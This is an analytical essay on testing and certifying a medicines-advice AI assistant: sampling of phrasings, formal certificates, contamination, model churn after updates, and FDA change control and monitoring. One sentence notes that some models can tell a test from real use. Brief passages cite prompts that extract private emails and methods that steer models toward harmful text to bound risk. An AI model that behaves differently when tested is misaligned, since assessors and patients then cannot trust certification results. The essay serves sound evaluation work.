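The assessor can estimate *r* from the flip rate and the mean accuracy *p*:

*r* = 1 − flip rate / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

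When mean accuracy is 90% and *r* = 0.6, two phrasings of a question get different marks about 7% of the time. For Tool A, which never changed its answer, *r* is 1, so its 1,000 answers gave only as much information about its accuracy as 100 independent answers would.

If the assistant scores 90% on the 10,000 answers, an assessor who treats them as independent will report a lower confidence bound of 89.5%, but the correct bound is about 88.1%. The original test, with 500 questions in one phrasing each, gave a bound of 87.6%, so twenty times as many answers raised it by half a percentage point. New questions would have raised the bound much more, as the table shows for *r* = 0.6.

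| Questions | Phrasings of each | Answers | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 806 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,563 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 2,941 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The design in the last row measures mean accuracy best, but it needs 10,000 answer keys and cannot show which questions the assistant answers differently when the wording changes. Extra phrasings of each question are worth including because they show this, and because the score then measures accuracy on users' wording instead of the assessor's.

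*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026), a study of software that reads patients' notes and works out the order of events, contains an extreme case. One experiment needed 1,000 notes with the evidence about timing removed, but a fault in the preparation turned them all into the same short text. A language model correctly declined to answer every time, and Andrew counts the 1,000 results as one observation.

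The formula also assumes that errors on different questions are independent. If every question appears in the same ten styles and the assistant cannot handle one of them, its errors will occur together across questions. The result then describes those ten styles well, but ten is a small sample of the ways people write.

### Claims about single questions

A good average does not guarantee a good answer to the one question a patient on warfarin cares about. An assessor might therefore want to show that the assistant answers each question correctly in at least 95% of the phrasings people could use. Under the zero-failure rule, the assistant must answer 59 phrasings of each question without an error, which comes to 29,500 answers for 500 questions.

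Good products would do badly in such a test. A question that the assistant gets right in 99% of phrasings has about a 55% chance (0.99⁵⁹) of a faultless run, so it would fail the rule about 45% of the time. Weaker products could also pass some questions by luck. If the assistant were right in exactly 95% of phrasings on all 500 questions, about 24 questions would still pass. To have 95% confidence in all 500 claims together, the assessor would need 180 faultless phrasings per question, or 90,000 answers in total, and a question with a true accuracy of 99% would then fail more than 80% of the time.

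Andrew's study shows that a per-question rule can easily be impossible to meet. The software had to decide, for example, whether a diagnosis came before a treatment. Andrew took 30 notes about invented patients and made 100 copies of each, with one or two edits per copy, such as an abbreviation, a misread character or a synonym. The software earned a certificate for a note only if the lower bound on its rate of stable results was at least 99% for both its answer and its supporting evidence. But even 100 stable results out of 100 give a lower bound of 94.8%, so a perfect system would have failed. Andrew reports the mistake and calculates that each note needed 528 copies.

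The trouble arose partly because a single setting controlled both the required stability and the risk of error, so stricter confidence also meant a higher pass mark. In a second run with looser settings, the required stability fell to 95%, and 72 faultless copies would have been enough. A Mistral language model earned certificates for 5 of 20 notes in that run. These certificates cover stability but not accuracy, and the same model had answered only about 62% of a larger set of notes correctly.

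### Formal certificates

Computer scientists also use the word "certificate" for a mathematical guarantee about a model's behaviour. Some of these guarantees cover every change to the input of a given size, including the worst one, which a test on a sample of phrasings cannot do.

The best-known method of this kind is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed for image classifiers. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose there are two labels, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the leading label to at least a share *p* of noisy copies. Then no change to the picture smaller than

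*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, *R* is about 1.16. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 100 pixels by about a tenth of the full range.

Cohen and colleagues consider all classifiers that give the leading label to at least a share *p* of the noisy copies. They prove that even the one a small change could fool most easily keeps its majority for that label within the radius. The software has to estimate *p* by sampling, so the guarantee carries a small, chosen risk of error.

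On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of pictures. For 49%, it was right and the method could guarantee the label against any change of size less than 0.5. A smoothed classifier that could guarantee labels at size 3 did so for only 12% of pictures. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and doesn't cover larger changes, even ones a person would find trivial, such as moving the whole picture sideways.

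Changes to text have no equally natural measure of size. Replacing "ibuprofen" with "nurofen" changes one word and keeps the answer, while inserting "no longer" before "take warfarin" adds two words and reverses it. Some researchers have smoothed over random word deletions, but these often destroy the sentence. *CluCERT* (2025) instead filters out less informative words, then substitutes synonyms chosen with a dictionary-like database and embeddings. Its guarantee applies to the filtered text. A man who types "on warfarin, back is killing me, nurofen ok?" has done much more than swap synonyms, so this kind of guarantee would provide little assurance about his message.

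Koomullil's certificates cover a finite, declared list of perturbations, so they don't require measuring the size of a rewording. Proof-checking software can verify that a calculation holds for everything on the list. Someone must separately check the assumption that the listed rewordings mean the same as the original.

Another group of researchers gives up the worst case and certifies a probability. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), the method begins with a knowledge graph, a database in which diseases and medicines are points and relations such as "treats" are links between them. A program then repeats the following steps:

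1. It picks a random part of the graph with a fixed shape, such as one medicine linked to two diseases.
2. It turns that part into a question with a randomly chosen template, for instance asking which medicine treats one disease but is unsafe with the other.
3. It adds text that contains the answer and, in the harder version, shuffles this text and mixes in irrelevant passages.
4. It gives the model a choice of answers and marks the reply.

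After 250 such questions, the standard binomial calculation gives lower and upper bounds on the chance that the tool correctly answers a random question from the same program. Each draw can use a new question and a new wording, so the answers are independent. But the method cannot identify which questions are unstable.

The researchers wrote nine such programs for medical questions. The table gives the average bounds across the nine programs and the score on a fixed set of questions with standard names and no noise.

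| Model | Fixed questions | Bounds without noise | Bounds with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 98% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 97% | 91–97% | 84–92% |

With a pass mark of 90%, GPT-4o would pass easily on the fixed questions, but its lower bound with noise is 85%. Phi-3 scores slightly higher than Llama on the fixed questions but clearly lower with noise. The noisy version also had more tempting wrong options, so the irrelevant text may not explain the whole drop in scores. The models date from 2024, and an average over nine programs can hide a bad result on one of them. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) is the peer-reviewed version of this work.

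Members of the same group have applied the idea to other properties. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The test puts the same random text in front of every prompt in a set, and software checks whether the replies show bias. Each set counts as one observation. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such tests. One test found that Qwen-VL gives a safe driving instruction at most 10% of the time for right turns in the rain. Another found, with 95% confidence, that the small model Qwen-3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address when prompts try to extract it.

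Chaudhary and colleagues argue that a statistical guarantee is the strongest available for products in use, because the inputs are so varied that some failures are inevitable and outsiders cannot inspect many companies' models. This seems right, but such a guarantee holds only for the distribution of prompts that the program defines. The result for right turns in the rain does not show how Qwen-VL handles left turns in sunshine, and the bias certificates describe average behaviour over the random text, not under the worst text an attacker could find.

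A certificate for the medicines assistant based on messages without typing errors would guarantee nothing about how it handles misspelt ones. The method's advantage is that the distribution of messages is written as a program, so a pharmacist or regulator can ask what it leaves out.

### Five requirements

No single number can support premise 4. The assessor needs evidence about average accuracy, dependence on wording, the worst errors, changes of meaning and different users. The table applies these five requirements to the medicines assistant. A question counts as unstable if the assistant gets some of its ten phrasings right and others wrong. The limits are illustrative, but the pass rules follow from them at 95% confidence.

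| Claim to support | Test | Rule for passing | Extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy is at least 90% | 500 random questions in 10 sampled user phrasings | Score of about 91.8%, if *r* = 0.6 | 5,000 |
| At most 20% of questions are unstable | The same answers | At most 84 unstable questions | 0 |
| At least 99% of messages about dangerous combinations get a warning | 473 different questions, one phrasing each | At most 1 missed warning | 473 |
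| Each of the 20 gravest questions gets a warning in at least 95% of phrasings | 93 phrasings of each | At most 1 missed warning per question | 1,860 |
| Both answers are right in at least 80% of pairs with a changed meaning | 300 edited questions, each paired with an original | At least 252 pairs right | 300 |
| Accuracy is at least 85% in each of four groups of users | 300 messages on different questions from each group | At least 266 right in each group | 1,200 |

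The bound on mean accuracy replaces the old pass mark of 450 out of 500. The phrasings have to be a random sample of users' messages, or the bound will not apply to the tool's accuracy on those messages. The assessor does not have to assume a value for *r*, the correlation between results on phrasings of the same question, because bootstrapping whole questions with all their phrasings accounts for it.

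The limit on unstable questions protects against an error in that sampling. If users choose among the tested phrasings in different proportions from the test, accuracy can fall, but not below the share of questions that the assistant gets right in every phrasing. Under the beta distribution, a common model of how accuracy varies between questions, an assistant with a mean accuracy of 93% and *r* = 0.6 would get about 84% of questions right in every phrasing, and 14% would be unstable. A limit of zero would be unreasonable, since a question with a true accuracy of 99% has nearly a 10% chance of at least one wrong answer in ten phrasings. Checking the limit still requires much less testing than certifying each question, because the 500 questions together support a single claim about the share that are unstable.

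A test for dangerous errors needs two rules because each covers what the other misses. Asking 473 different questions once each gives independent answers and supports a strong claim about the overall error rate. But the test might include the combination of ibuprofen and warfarin only once, so an assistant could miss that danger in most phrasings and still pass. Asking each of the gravest questions in 93 phrasings would expose this. The second rule permits one miss per question so that good products are less likely to fail. An assistant that gives the warning in 99.9% of phrasings would pass all 20 questions about 92% of the time. If the rule instead required 59 phrasings of each question with no misses, the same assistant would pass only about 31% of the time.

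Even these rules cannot establish that an error is extremely rare. Researchers who study harmful outputs also have difficulty measuring rare events. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary sampling usually finds no harmful output from a well-trained model, so the lower bound on the probability of harm is zero. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful text during generation, which gives a higher lower bound that is still mathematically valid. An assessor could use such a bound to reject a product, but not to approve one, because approval requires an upper bound on the probability of harm.

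The rule on changed meanings stops an assistant from passing by warning about everything, provided that half of the edits remove a danger. The 80% figure follows from the overall pass mark, because an assistant that is right on 90% of the originals and 90% of the edited versions must get both right in at least 80% of pairs. This rule may be the hardest to meet. The best model in the medication tests by Hou and colleagues got fewer than half of the pairs right, although the medicines assistant would have the leaflets to help it.

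For the last requirement, the groups might be people writing in a second language, people with dyslexia, people over 75 and people with little schooling. Members of each group should write their own messages. Because the assistant must pass in every group, testing four groups doesn't increase the risk of certifying an assistant that falls below 85% in any of them. The 85% limit is lower than the overall one so that a good product seldom fails by chance. If the assistant's true accuracy is 93% in every group, it will almost certainly pass all four. The assessor could also adapt Chaudhary and colleagues' method for testing bias, sending the same question with different personal details and comparing the replies. This should be done only with details that should not affect the advice, which rules out details such as pregnancy.

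Suppose the company improves the assistant and submits it to this test. It scores 93%, with 71 unstable questions, which meets the first two requirements. But it misses 5 warnings in the 473 messages about dangerous combinations, four of them in messages that use a brand name. With five misses, the company can claim a warning rate of only about 97.8%, so the assistant fails. The company now knows what to correct, and the assessor needs new questions for the next attempt.

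### The cost of the evidence

The whole test requires 8,833 answers, nearly 18 times the original 500. A small company could reasonably object that only its largest competitors can afford this.

The medical certificates described above took 10 to 20 minutes for 250 answers, and at that speed the whole test would run in 6 to 12 hours. The human work would take longer. If two pharmacists check each message and need a minute each, they will spend nearly 300 hours, not counting grading. But they check the messages once for all products, so an assessor with 20 applicants could spread those hours across all of them.

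Applying this rule only to the questions where a wrong answer could do the most harm reduces the testing most. Testing 93 phrasings of all 500 questions would take 46,500 answers, while testing 93 phrasings of the 20 most serious takes 1,860. A wrong answer about whether a tablet contains lactose can matter, but it seldom justifies the same effort as a missed bleeding risk. Pharmacists independent of the company should choose the 20 questions before the test, because a company would prefer a list that suited its product.

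Adaptive sampling, in which the assessor decides as results come in whether to continue, can reduce the number of samples further. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of the work on bias, describes a program that keeps sampling until the lower bound rises above a threshold or the upper bound falls below it. The published version uses a fixed number of samples. An adaptive stopping rule has to account for repeated checks, because recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every answer gives the assessor many chances of a lucky result.

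Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, is one such rule. To distinguish a true accuracy of 94% from one of 90%, the assessor keeps a running total. Each right answer adds ln(0.94/0.90), about 0.043, and each wrong one adds ln(0.06/0.10), about −0.511. The assistant passes when the total reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. The risk of passing an assistant whose true accuracy is 90% is about 5%, as is the risk of failing one whose true accuracy is 94%. A fixed-length test with the same risks would need about 490 questions.

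| True accuracy | Average number of questions before a decision |
|---|---|
| 98% | about 90 |
| 94% | about 260 |
| 92% | about 380 |
| 90% | about 220 |
| 80% | about 45 |

A single run can last longer than the fixed test, especially when the true accuracy lies between the two figures. The method suits the results by group, where every message concerns a new question, but not the count of unstable questions, which needs all ten phrasings of each question.

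For the 20 most serious questions, the assessor could start with 72 phrasings of each. The assistant passes a question if it misses no warnings and fails if it misses two or more. If it misses exactly one, the assessor tries 26 more phrasings and requires a warning in all of them. An assistant that gives the warning in exactly 95% of phrasings of a question has just under a 5% chance of passing it. Testing an assistant that gives the warning in 99.9% of phrasings would take about 74 phrasings per question on average, instead of 93.

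The order of the tests matters too. An assistant that misses 5% of warnings about dangerous combinations will, on average, make its second mistake after 40 messages. If the assessor tests these warnings first, a dangerous product fails within an hour, before anyone has paid for the other 8,000 answers.

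## Why a passed test may not hold in use

Even if the medicines assistant passes the whole test, someone who relies on the certificate a year later is still assuming premise 5, that the product in use is the one tested and behaves as it did in the test. This premise may be false if the company fitted the product to the test, or if the product, its users or the facts about medicines have changed since.

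### Fitting to the test

A company can fit its product to a test without meaning to. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, which may include published test questions, sometimes with their answers. Researchers call this contamination. It raises the score on those questions without making the model better at others.

A developer can look for contamination by searching its training text for long runs of words from the test. Outsiders usually have no access to that text, and the search misses translations and paraphrases. A tester without access can give the model the first half of a published question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If the software reveals the model's probabilities, the tester can also compare the probability of the questions in their published order with their probability in random orders. If the model never saw the test,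 the published order is no more likely than any other to get the highest probability, so it has a 1% chance of ranking above 99 random orders. None of these checks can prove that a model has not seen the questions, because it may have learned the answers without memorising the text.

Comparing scores on public questions and altered versions of them gives more direct evidence. Most models lost accuracy when Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased public questions, but memorised answers and faulty paraphrases could both explain that. A tester could separate the two by also rewording unpublished questions. If accuracy falls by 4 points on the public questions and by 1 point on the unpublished ones, the rewording itself probably accounts for about 1 point of the drop, and familiarity with the public text for the other 3.

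Secret questions are the usual remedy, but they don't stay secret for long if each test reveals some of them to the same supplier. Suppose an assessor has a bank of 5,000 questions and draws 500 at random for each test. If every product tested uses the same supplier's model, that supplier's logs will contain more than half the bank after seven tests. The assessor could retire each question after one use, but would then need 500 new questions and answer keys for every test. Retiring questions after a few uses is cheaper. The monthly updates in China's standard offer little protection if the provider writes the bank itself.

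Secrecy also fails if the company can generate similar questions. If an assessor uses a well-known language model to write the phrasings, the company could have the same model reword thousands of its own questions and tune the assistant on them. The assistant would get better at answering that model's tidy paraphrases, but not necessarily at answering messages like "on warfarin, back is killing me, nurofen ok?" Such tuning is harmless, even useful, if the phrasings closely resemble what users write. The assessor should therefore include messages from real people and compare the assistant's results on them with its results on the machine-written phrasings.

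Some models can also tell a test from real use, which weakens any test result, however secret the questions.

### Equal scores with different answers

After certification, the company may rewrite the assistant's instructions or change the software that finds the leaflets. The supplier may replace the language model or compress it, which usually means storing its numbers less precisely so that it is cheaper to run. The obvious check is to repeat the test and compare the scores, for example to see whether the old and new versions both score 90% on the same 1,000 questions.

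| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 840 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The score is the same, but 120 of the 1,000 marks (12%) have changed. This share is called churn. If a pharmacy had a list of the old version's 100 errors, 60 of them would no longer apply, and the list would be missing 60 new ones. The new errors could also be more serious, for example about warfarin instead of lactose in tablets.

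Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured churn in 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median churn was 12%, while the median change in score was 2.2 percentage points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

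The results came from a collection of 2023 models that volunteers had compressed and a collection of versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the software company Red Hat and its subsidiary Neural Magic had compressed and tested.

| Measure | Volunteers' versions | Red Hat's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in score | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
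| Comparisons showing that accuracy stayed within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Comparisons showing a difference in accuracy | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Comparisons showing neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

A few comparisons count in two rows, because a difference can be real but smaller than 2 points. Red Hat's versions changed far fewer answers, but churn was still about five times the change in score. Most tests in both collections were too small to show whether compression mattered.

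These collections are not a random sample of compressed models, and their figures may not apply to other kinds of update. A new model version usually differs from the old one much more than a compressed copy does, so its churn could well be higher. Some churn may also appear when nothing has changed, so an assessor should run the old version twice before comparing it with the new one.

Singh also examined 16 claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged. None of the sources had said in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, and none had published question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim. Singh does not call any of the claims false, but a company whose supplier promises "negligible" loss would usually have to run its own test to check the claim.

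### Testing an update

A test that finds no difference between two versions has not shown that they are equally accurate, because a small test can miss a large difference. Singh recommends an equivalence test. The company declares a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and runs both versions on the same questions. The update passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies inside the margin. When the two scores are equal, the interval extends this far on either side of zero:

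1.645 × √(*d* / *n*)

Here *d* is the churn and *n* is the number of questions. In the example, *d* is 0.12 and *n* is 1,000, so the interval runs from −1.8 to +1.8 points. The update passes with a margin of 2 points but would fail with a margin of 1 point.

The company was lucky that the scores came out equal. Two equally accurate versions with this much churn would often differ by a point or more by chance, and would pass the 1,000-question test only about one time in seven. Singh calculates that 1,855 questions would give them an 80% chance of passing, but the formula allows for chance differences in only one direction. When both directions are counted, the chance of passing with 1,855 questions is about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 2,570 questions.

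This test measures only average accuracy, so a new version that passes may still be unsafe. A pharmacist should read the 60 new errors, and the assistant should retake the tests on dangerous combinations. The company should compare each update with the certified version instead of the previous one. Otherwise, with a margin of 2 points, ten updates that each lowered accuracy by 1.5 points could all pass, although together they would lower it by 15 points.

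The marking has to stay the same too. In a small experiment with one model and one set of mathematics problems, Singh changed only the software that picked out the final answer from each reply, and the score for the same replies rose from 23% to 57%.

### Change control plans and suppliers

Requiring a new approval for every update would discourage companies from correcting faults. The FDA instead allows companies to use a predetermined change control plan, on which it issued final guidance in 2025. In this plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. It must submit the plan with its original application, according to *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary of the agency's discussion paper by the law firm Crowell & Moring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company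 can make those changes without a new submission.

For the medicines assistant, a plan might let the company adopt a new model if the new version passes an equivalence test and misses no more warnings than the original test allowed. It could also let the company add leaflets every week with a shorter test. If the original product covered only adults, adding advice on children's doses would probably fall outside the plan because it changes what the product is for.

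A plan works less well when the supplier of the underlying model makes the change. The company may have little information about the model, a problem Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, also describes. The company may not know that anything has changed. Simpson and colleagues noticed the apparent change in Claude Opus 4.6 only because they repeated their test.

The FDA has not settled who should do what in this situation, and the discussion paper includes this among its questions to the public, according to Innolitics. The paper also suggests a voluntary file in which a supplier could confidentially give the agency details of its model, including commitments to announce updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that this is like the maker of a drug capsule telling the FDA the capsule's ingredients without revealing them to the drug company. The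 file would help reviewers, but a supplier that sells mainly to other industries has little reason to submit one.

Companies can protect themselves from model changes by paying for access to a fixed version and requiring notice before the supplier withdraws it. They can also run an open model on their own servers, which gives them full control over updates but limits their choice of models. Innolitics has proposed repeating a test every night to catch unannounced changes.

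A nightly test should compare individual answers as well as scores. Suppose the assistant answers 200 fixed questions every night and normally about 4 marks change. If the supplier installs a model with 12% churn, about 24 marks will change, which is hard to miss even if the score stays the same. The supplier may soon have all 200 questions in its logs. That matters little for the nightly test, which only has to detect a change, but it means the company should not take the questions from the assessor's secret bank.

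Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* points out that the FDA's paper omits the agency's earlier distinction between "locked" algorithms, which stay fixed after approval, and "adaptive" ones, which keep changing. The medicines assistant would be hard to classify because its maker might change nothing for a year while the supplier replaced the model twice.

### Changes in users, topics and facts

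Accuracy can fall even if the product stays the same. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly but only 70% of questions about a new weight-loss drug. When questions about the drug make up 2% of the total, overall accuracy is 94.5%. If the drug becomes popular and that share rises to 20%, accuracy falls to 90%. The users can change as well. A pharmacy chain might put the assistant in its shops, where people dictate their questions, or translate the website into Polish. The original test provides little evidence of how the assistant will handle speech-recognition errors or Polish brand names.

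Changes in the facts are harder to detect because they can also make the answer key wrong. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a medicine, an assistant that uses the old leaflet will still score perfectly against the old key, while one that uses the new leaflet will give the right dose and lose a mark. Someone therefore has to update the key whenever a leaflet changes, preferably before the next test.

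Official sources can also disagree. A manufacturer's leaflet might tell patients to avoid a drug combination that a national guideline allows under supervision. The assessor has to decide in advance which source takes priority, or accept only replies that mention the disagreement. Otherwise the assistant's mark could depend on which document it happened to find.

The US government launched its America.gov chatbot in September 2026 with a promise of answers "only from official government sources". Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who on the day of the launch attacked officials for telling people to defer to experts. Restricting a chatbot to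 official sources may reduce invented claims, but its answers will then change when an agency rewrites its advice, whether or not the evidence has changed.

### Monitoring in place of evidence before sale

Because so much can change after approval, the FDA's discussion paper considers accepting more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring describe three possible parts of such monitoring:

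1. The company repeats the benchmark tests periodically against thresholds set in advance.
2. Clinicians review a sample of real questions and replies.
3. The company watches for falling performance caused by changes in users, data or the underlying model.

Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. It says a study before sale examines one version of a product on one group of people, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it has earned anything. Monitoring covers later versions and can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics's clients would benefit from the change, but its argument applies to the problem with rephrasing, because monitoring collects actual users' messages.

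The main objection is that monitoring finds an error only after a patient has received it. Suppose the assistant answers 100,000 questions a month, 2% of them about dangerous combinations, and omits the warning in 5% of those. It then omits 100 warnings a month. If clinicians review 200 randomly chosen replies a month, they will take about five months on average to find the first omission, and by then there will have been about 500. A test before sale can concentrate on dangerous combinations and would usually expose the same weakness within a few dozen messages, before any patient had acted on the advice.

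Clinicians could find these errors sooner by reviewing mainly replies to questions that mention risky medicines. But the software that selects the questions might fail to recognise "nurofen" for the same reason the assistant does, so clinicians should also review some randomly chosen replies.

Waiting for complaints would be even less reliable. A patient who bleeds after taking ibuprofen may not know that the advice was wrong, and the hospital may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A company also has little incentive to search hard for errors that could make it lose its certificate. Kayla Cristales, another lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies' own updates. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that she welcomes the focus on monitoring because current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should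 ensure that their products keep working, but says that in her experience they do not always do so.

There is little experience with generative AI to show whether the trade would work. An official told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none that used generative AI. Innolitics, however, describes one cleared product, from UpDoc, as using a language model for conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it. The FDA's TEMPO pilot also lets makers sell some digital health products without prior approval while they collect data from real use. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

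Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA guidance already allows data collected after a device goes on sale to settle some remaining questions about its effectiveness. In her experience as a regulatory consultant, the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She adds that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, and the Mondaq article says the approach as a whole would almost certainly require changes to the law. The FDA says the paper does not address that question.

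The trade is reasonable for errors that are hard to predict and unlikely to cause serious harm, such as a confusing reply to an unusual question about storing tablets. It is a poor way to handle dangers that pharmacists can list in advance. The medicines assistant should have to pass the tests on dangerous combinations before anyone uses it. A regulator could accept more uncertainty about other errors if the company first released the assistant to a few thousand people and clinicians reviewed a large share of its replies.

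### What the comments say

The FDA's consultation closed on 19 October 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports scaling both evidence and monitoring to a product's risk. It objects to sharp boundaries between risk categories because companies might design products to stay just below a boundary instead of making them safer. It also wants the FDA to give examples of when a trial in the background of normal care, with nobody acting on the outputs, would provide enough evidence. Such a trial could reduce the need for monitoring to discover basic faults, since the device would handle real questions without affecting patients.

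The Chamber also asks the FDA not to assume that products for patients are riskier than products for doctors. It distinguishes a tool that offers information for a future appointment from one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is sensible, but it would not help the medicines assistant much, because a patient can act on its advice within minutes.

Earlier consultations had revealed disagreement over how much needs to change. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported in January 2025 that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, considered the FDA's existing powers before and after sale sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency needed to update its approval routes. The American Hospital Association, in separate comments on AI devices described in the medical equipment magazine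 24x7, warned against monitoring that is "overly burdensome and resource-intensive". Hospitals have reason to worry, since clinicians who review an assistant's replies have less time for patients. If the company saves money by testing less before sale, it should pay for the reviews.

### When to retest

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on what should trigger a reassessment of an AI device, as Crowell & Moring reported. A full retest after every change would be too expensive, and many changes affect only part of the product. The following rules would fit each retest of the medicines assistant to what changed.

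| Event | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| The company or supplier replaces or compresses the model | An equivalence test against the certified version, and all tests on dangerous combinations |
| The company changes the instructions, settings, filters or search software | The same tests |
| An official source revises a leaflet | An updated answer key, and tests on the medicines concerned |
| The company adds a language, a group of users or speech input | A new set of messages from those users |
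| Nightly churn jumps, or the mix of topics shifts | An investigation, then a test of the affected part |
| A clinician confirms a missed warning about a dangerous combination | An immediate block on that subject, then a test with many phrasings |
| Secret questions leak | A retest on new questions |
| A year passes without any of these events | A test on a fresh sample of users' messages |

A change in the instructions should go through the same tests as a new model because its effects are just as hard to predict. Simpson and colleagues found this when their attempted correction to the instructions made Claude Opus 4.6 much less accurate.

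The assessor should list in the certificate the events that trigger a retest and require the company to report each one. If the rules required a retest only after a "significant" change, the company would have to decide whether its own update was significant before anyone had tested it.

The rules also have to allow for bad luck. An assistant with a 94% chance of passing one test has less than a 50% chance of passing twelve quarterly tests in a row. After a single narrow failure on overall accuracy, the assessor should therefore run a larger test, with its size and pass mark fixed in advance, before deciding whether to withdraw the certificate. If the assistant fails on dangerous combinations, the company should stop it from answering questions about them until it passes again.
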